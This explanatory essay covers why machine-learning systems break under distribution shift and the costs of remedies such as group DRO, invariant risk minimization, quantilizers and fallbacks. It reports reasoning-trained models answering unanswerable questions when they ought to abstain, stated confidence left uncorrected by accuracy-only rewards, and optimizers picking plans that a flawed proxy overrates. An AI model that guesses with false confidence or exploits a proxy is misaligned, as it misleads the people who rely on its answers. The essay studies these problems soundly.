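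On short strings, accuracy and perplexity (lower is better) improved together, with a correlation of −0.94 between accuracy and log perplexity. On long strings the correlation was positive, so more accurate copies tended to have worse perplexity. The most accurate copy on long strings had one of the worst perplexities there and was also one of the most confident.

Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply because its logarithm is the average log loss. On a yes-or-no task, a model with 60% accuracy that is always 60% confident has an average log loss of 0.67. A model with 65% accuracy that is always 95% confident has a loss of 1.08, which is worse even though it makes fewer mistakes. The second model would need about 79% accuracy to match the first.

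This experiment shows that which copy is more brittle can depend on how brittleness is measured. It doesn't show that training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data. The most accurate copy is the best choice for someone who needs only the model's answers, but another copy may be better for someone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one small network on an artificial task where Transformers are known to perform poorly on inputs of new lengths.

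The same researchers prove a limit on Transformers that applies however long developers train them. Suppose a Transformer of a common type can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length. If one zero in a long enough string becomes a one, the network's output changes so little that it still produces only zeros. The mistake barely raises perplexity, which averages over all the bits. In a string of 1,000 bits, if the network assigns 99% probability to the correct value of every bit except the one it gets wrong, and 1% to the correct value of that one, the logarithm of perplexity rises only from 0.010 to 0.015. The training signal for the mistake also shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer, so more training of the same kind may not correct it.

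### Training models to reason

Developers train many recent language models to reason through a problem before answering, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, such as those with missing information or a false premise. It found that models with reasoning training were generally worse at this than comparable models without it, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes.

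The result fits the argument that tests reward guessing, since rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to abstain. Comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts is also closer to a controlled test than comparing unrelated models, although the two versions can differ in more than the reward. The harm occurs on unanswerable questions, which a model should decline to answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training makes models less accurate on unfamiliar questions that have answers.

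Rewarding only correct answers also does nothing to keep a model's stated confidence accurate. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the model gets the same reward for an answer whether its stated confidence is 60% or 100%. Training can then move that confidence up or down without affecting the reward.

Developers could correct this by including confidence in the reward. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the model's stated confidence. The reward could be

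$$y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports a confidence of $q$, the average reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. With a 60% chance, its average reward is 0.36 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still benefits from finding better answers.

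With this reward, the same kind of optimization should improve calibration on the training questions. The model could still be overconfident on other kinds of question, because those don't affect the reward.

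## What makes systems less brittle, and what does it cost?

A reward that counts confidence as well as accuracy changes what training optimizes. Several other remedies for brittleness also replace average accuracy on the training data with a different target. Others broaden the data, limit the optimization, or change only the system around the model. All of them reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions, require more data and computing, or leave some cases that the system no longer handles.

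### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a model can fail a small group almost completely with little effect on the total. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the highest loss the model could have under any distribution in a chosen set. In group DRO, a developer divides the training examples into groups, and the set contains every possible mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. Training therefore looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

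$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,l(f(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\,\bigr]$$

In the cows and camels example, a model that relies on the background is right 95% of the time but always wrong about cows on sand. A model that relies on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time in every group. Ordinary training favors the background. Switching to group DRO shifts the model toward the shape and lowers its average accuracy by five points.

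Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks. The first used Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water. The second was recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The third used MultiNLI, where the model had to decide how two sentences relate, and pairs containing words such as "never" were usually contradictions.

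With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the method has little left to reduce. The network still fails on new examples from the rare group. The method worked much better when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. The table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy for the worst group.

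| Task | Ordinary training, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 60.0% | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Compared with full-length ordinary training, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points. Early stopping without group DRO hurt results on both image tasks, because a network that can't fit all the data loses accuracy on the rare group first. Longer ordinary training raised both average and worst-group accuracy on these tasks, the opposite of what the third claim implies.

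The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut in advance and label every training example with its group. The smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 images. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data, so it doesn't extend to a bird photographed in a city.

### Rules that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to work in environments that are absent from training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle together data from different places or times, which discards information about which cues are stable. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The best weight to give the background then differs between the countries, but the best weight for the cow's shape may be the same.

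IRM looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. A classifier that uses the background can't meet the condition in both countries, so the features must exclude the background. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the researchers replaced the condition with a penalty that grows as the classifier departs from the best one for each environment.

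They tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the researchers had reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

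| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy with color reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered accuracy by about 17 points in the training environments and raised it by about 50 where the color was misleading. The grayscale network was more accurate than IRM in both, but developers can remove the color only if they already know it is the shortcut.

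In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski examined when IRM can be expected to work. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would come from the method and not from a small sample. When the observed data are a linear function of the underlying features, and IRM learns linear features, it finds the intended rule if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise it relies on some of the unstable ones. With 100 unstable background features, a developer would need data from 101 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a result in which the required number of environments grows with the size of the problem, though two were often enough in their experiments.

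Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear data, a predictor can nearly match the best score on IRM's penalized target and behave almost exactly like the intended rule on the training data, yet act like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable cues reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but a developer who had one couldn't detect the problem from the training environments.

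### Ordinary training, done carefully

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for this problem, usually tested with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training with eight specialized methods. The test used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or wildlife cameras in different places. The researchers held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

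Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains. The best specialized method, CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

Ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four collections where the researchers compared them. They credit a larger network, careful tuning, more training data in one case, and augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). These standard ways to raise in-distribution accuracy also raised accuracy in new domains, consistent with the straight-line relationship Miller and colleagues found. The study shows that a gain over a weakly tuned baseline is poor evidence for a method, but it doesn't rule out the earlier methods,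 some of which may also improve with the same techniques.

Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds are compatible with its DomainBed average because the two benchmarks test different things. Every Waterbirds group appears in the training data, and group DRO gives the rare ones more influence. DomainBed leaves the test domain out of training, so changing the balance among known groups doesn't directly prepare a model for it.

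Robustness also depends on how developers choose a model's settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, IRM and ordinary training both averaged about 52% on Colored MNIST. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. These averages include test environments in which color still helps, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% above. Developers who select for accuracy in familiar conditions will tend to discard the versions that ignore the shortcut, because those versions score lower there, but developers preparing for an unknown environment have no data from it to guide their choice.

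Ordinary training matches the specialized methods but still isn't robust. It got only 47.2% right on wildlife photographs from a new camera location. Later studies, including one by Yao and colleagues using data from later years, have mostly confirmed that specialized methods add little.

### When benchmarks disagree

A method can still be worth using if it reliably helps with one kind of problem, such as shortcuts, but the usual tests of shortcut resistance can rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds, the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues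 had proposed, came second to last on NICO++.

The researchers then set three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To judge similarity, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

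Reweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in training, which discourages the model from using the shortcut. This helps the worst group a lot when $K$ is high. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting didn't help. The results on the two benchmarks therefore differ partly because the benchmarks measure different things, and NICO++ is hard for reasons other than a shortcut.

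Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute $K$ for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. On five of eight data sets, this matched or beat both choosing by an average over all benchmarks and choosing by an average over the valid ones. But it never won by much more than one point, and on one data set it did nearly eight points worse than choosing by the valid benchmarks. More encouragingly, three simple methods (reweighting, showing small groups more often, and group DRO) all had fairly high worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks.

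Even for a single kind of shift, how methods rank can depend on the strength of the shift. For *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialized methods. They then tested the networks at ten levels of noise. For each method, the table shows the average accuracy at levels 4, 5 and 6 of the three networks that did best at level 4. Among the specialized methods, mixup blends pairs of images and spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs.

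| Method | Small network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78%, 48%, 27% | 97%, 84%, 55% |
| IRM | 79%, 58%, 38% | 96%, 82%, 57% |
| Group DRO | 74%, 50%, 30% | 82%, 53%, 31% |
| Mixup | 93%, 84%, 69% | 85%, 49%, 27% |
| Spectral decoupling | 82%, 58%, 36% | 98%, 92%, 77% |

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with spectral decoupling were almost equally accurate at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6, a difference that a test stopping at level 4 would have missed. Mixup was far better than ordinary training with the small network but clearly worse with ResNet-50. The networks were chosen by their scores at level 4, some of which will have been lucky, so the falls are probably a little exaggerated, but luck can't explain falls of 20 to 50 points.

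These results weaken many claims of progress. A higher score on one benchmark shows that a method works better under one kind of shift, at one strength, in one kind of network. To show that it makes systems less brittle in general, researchers would need to show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training across several kinds and strengths of shift, and few methods have met even part of that standard.

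### Broader training data

Developers can add data from more conditions instead of changing the training method. In the cows and camels example, the background identifies the animal correctly in 95% of the training photographs and the shape does so in 90%. Suppose a developer adds photographs in which the background is right only 5% of the time. Once these make up more than about 5.6% of the training set, the background is right less than 90% of the time overall. The most accurate rule then follows the shape, so optimizing for accuracy also makes the model robust to a change of background. The developer has to pay for the extra photographs, and accuracy under the original conditions falls by five percentage points.

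Data augmentation costs less than collecting new examples because it alters existing ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. For example, if a developer randomly changes the colors of the training images, the network can no longer rely on color. This should raise accuracy in new conditions if the network had been using color as a shortcut. But the same change would do harm in a task where color matters, such as judging whether a skin lesion looks inflamed, so the developer has to know which differences are irrelevant to the answer.

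Some shifts apparently require training examples at several strengths, because adding only the most extreme examples doesn't always prepare a model for milder conditions. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this approach worked for noise but not for rotation. Networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than networks trained only on upright digits. For photographs with simulated low light, adding only the darkest images to the clean ones reduced accuracy under mild darkening and even on clean photographs.

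Pretraining on a very large dataset covers more conditions, but not all of them. Li and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP network and trained only a new last layer on clean digits. On clean digits, it was about as accurate as a network trained from scratch. At the mildest level of noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points further behind that network. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse under small rotations and much better under large ones. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data, while rotated objects are common. They didn't check the data, but the results fit the idea that CLIP does well on unusual pictures when its training data included similar ones.

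Broader data therefore works best against shifts that someone can identify in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that anyone who wants to classify cartoons should collect a small labelled set of cartoons rather than rely on a network trained on photographs. Agents that had learned to run to the end of a level instead of to the coin improved greatly once the coin was placed elsewhere in 2% of training levels. But in Go, training KataGo against one ring attack left it vulnerable to variations that nobody had thought to include.

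### Stopping short of the best score

Developers can also stop training early, which saves computing. In Teney and colleagues' experiments with tissue samples, early stopping would have preserved accuracy at the new hospital. On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, it made models trained the ordinary way perform worse on the rare group. Without data from the new conditions, a developer can't tell whether stopping early will help or when to stop.

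Satisficing means accepting any result that is good enough instead of insisting on the best. It helps only if the designer uses the freedom to choose among good-enough results to gain something else. The town that divides its budget among fires, floods and earthquakes could accept a slightly higher expected loss and, among the splits within that limit, choose the one that does best if the probabilities reverse.

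Robust satisficing turns this into a training method. The developer sets a tolerable loss, and the method finds the model whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the data move away from the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare it with a form of DRO that needs no groups and protects against every distribution within a distance $r$ of the training data. They derive upper limits on the excess loss in new conditions. Let $d$ be the distance between the old and new data. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the amount of protection, the limits are

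$$\text{ordinary: } L\,d \qquad \text{DRO: } L\max(d-r,\,0) + C_{\text{DRO}} \qquad \text{satisficing: } k\,d + C_{\text{RS}}$$

where $L$ is how fast the loss can grow with distance, $k$ is a smaller rate that the satisficing method achieves, and the two $C$ terms are the price of protection. The table uses the invented values $L = 2$, $k = 0.8$, $r = 0.2$ and a price of 0.2 for each method.

| Actual shift $d$ | Ordinary training | DRO | Robust satisficing |
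|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

If nothing changes, both methods have only drawbacks. DRO has the lower limit for a shift close to the one the developer planned for, and satisficing has the lower limit for a much larger one. The paper similarly finds that DRO is better when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, and that satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the developer has underestimated the size. Its evidence comes from proofs and simulated stock-ordering problems rather than tests on neural networks. It also notes that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

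Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a limit for systems that choose actions using an imperfect proxy. A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans a competent employee might propose. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share $q$, for instance the top 10%.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. The proxy is accurate for 999 of them, and their values are spread evenly from about 0 to 100. The remaining plan gets the highest score of all because of a flaw in the proxy, but its real value is −1,000.

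| Choice | Chance of the harmful plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% | 49 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1% | 84 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 10% | −10 |
| Plan with the highest score | 100% | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% gives most of the benefit of the proxy, while stricter selection makes things worse than no selection at all. The protection comes from a simple fact about probabilities. Picking from the top share $q$ makes any single plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm

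$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm under the base distribution}$$

With $q = 10\%$, the expected harm is at most ten times what it was when people chose plans in the usual way, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the proxy.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 5% of the usual plans were harmful and all of them scored highly, half of the quantilizer's choices would be harmful. The risk also accumulates, since a 1% chance of harm per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one harmful choice in 100. The system will seldom find an excellent plan that people would almost never propose, though finding such plans is often the reason for using AI. Choosing among ordinary plans also gives no protection if the world changes so that those plans become dangerous.

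### Learning from shocks

All these methods try to prepare a model before a shift occurs. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that AI safety should focus on how systems change afterward. They borrow the word "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve under stress. An antifragile system comes out of a shock better prepared for the next one, whereas a robust system withstands the shock and a resilient one recovers from it.

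Their definition compares the best possible policy in the real world, $\pi^*$, with the policy that looks best given what developers believe at time $t$, $\pi_t$. The robustness gap is the difference in their real value, and the measure of progress is roughly its average over time:

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t), \qquad \mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(t)$$

A system is antifragile if this average falls as $T$ grows and fragile if it rises. The comparison policy changes when the environment changes.

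Jin and Lee recommend repeated stress tests in simulations or sandboxes, outside testers, benchmarks that add new attacks, and a public register of known weaknesses like the one for software vulnerabilities. These measures need computing power and skilled staff that smaller laboratories may lack, and publishing a weakness can help attackers before anyone fixes it.

Some systems meet the definition without fitting the idea behind it. If the gap is 10 in the first period and 5 in every later one, the average keeps falling, from 10 to 7.5 to 6.7, although the system stopped improving after the second period. A falling average also doesn't show that shocks caused the improvement, because routine retraining could have the same effect. The gap is hard to measure too, since nobody knows the best possible policy in the real world. Jin and Lee suggest estimating the gap with detailed simulations,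 but a simulation leaves out events its makers didn't imagine, which are the ones they most want to prepare for.

They also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. The theorem they cite shows that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken beliefs would make a disastrous policy look best. Such surprises are therefore possible, but the theorem doesn't establish whether real developers hold such beliefs.

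No one has yet tested the central claim, that learning from small failures prepares a system for large and unfamiliar ones. Jin and Lee call designing methods that steadily shrink the gap an open problem. The Go experiments come closest to a test, and their results are discouraging. New attackers could still often beat a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence.

### Protecting the system around the model

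Engineers can also accept that a model is brittle and limit the damage. They can, for example, state an operating domain, the conditions for which they designed and tested the system, and use the system only within it. Waymo did this when it suspended freeway rides and kept its cars on other streets.

A system that excludes cases outside its domain handles fewer cases, and how many fewer depends on how well it detects that it has left that domain. Model A, introduced at the beginning, is 95% accurate inside its training conditions and 70% accurate outside them. If 10 cases in 100 come from outside, it makes 7.5 errors on average. If a detector excludes 80% of the outside cases and mistakenly excludes 5% of the inside ones, the model handles 87.5 cases and makes about 4.9 errors, while people or another system must handle the other 12.5. Fixed limits that don't depend on the model's confidence,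 such as a map boundary or a speed limit, are easier to check than a judgment that an input looks unfamiliar.

A system that reaches the limits of what it was designed to handle needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person. The fallback can fail when many systems need it at once. If a support team can answer 40 requests a minute and a power cut raises demand from 10 a minute to 100, then after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. Waymo's cars faced this kind of backlog in San Francisco. A car that stops safely on a quiet street may be a hazard in a busy intersection. Managers therefore have to plan the fallback for the worst event that could affect many systems at once, not the average day, and pay for capacity that is idle most of the time.

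Redundancy means adding a second system that can catch the first one's mistakes. If two sepsis alarms each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, only 4% of cases get past both. But if a shared weakness makes both fail in 15% of cases, slightly more than 15% get past both, and the second alarm adds little. Copies of one model may share such a weakness, as may separately developed models trained in a similar way. The ring attack beat several independently developed Go programs, so a vote among them would have been poor protection.

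A second system that works by a different method is more likely to fail on different cases, even if it is less accurate overall. For example, the simple program that compared dates helped language models that confused old and new versions of a web page. The two systems also need different sources of information, because two programs that read the same outdated database will repeat the same error. If staff respond whenever either system raises an alarm, they will also get more false alarms. Two independent sepsis alarms that each flag 10% of healthy patients will together flag 19%, nearly doubling the number of healthy patients that staff have to check.
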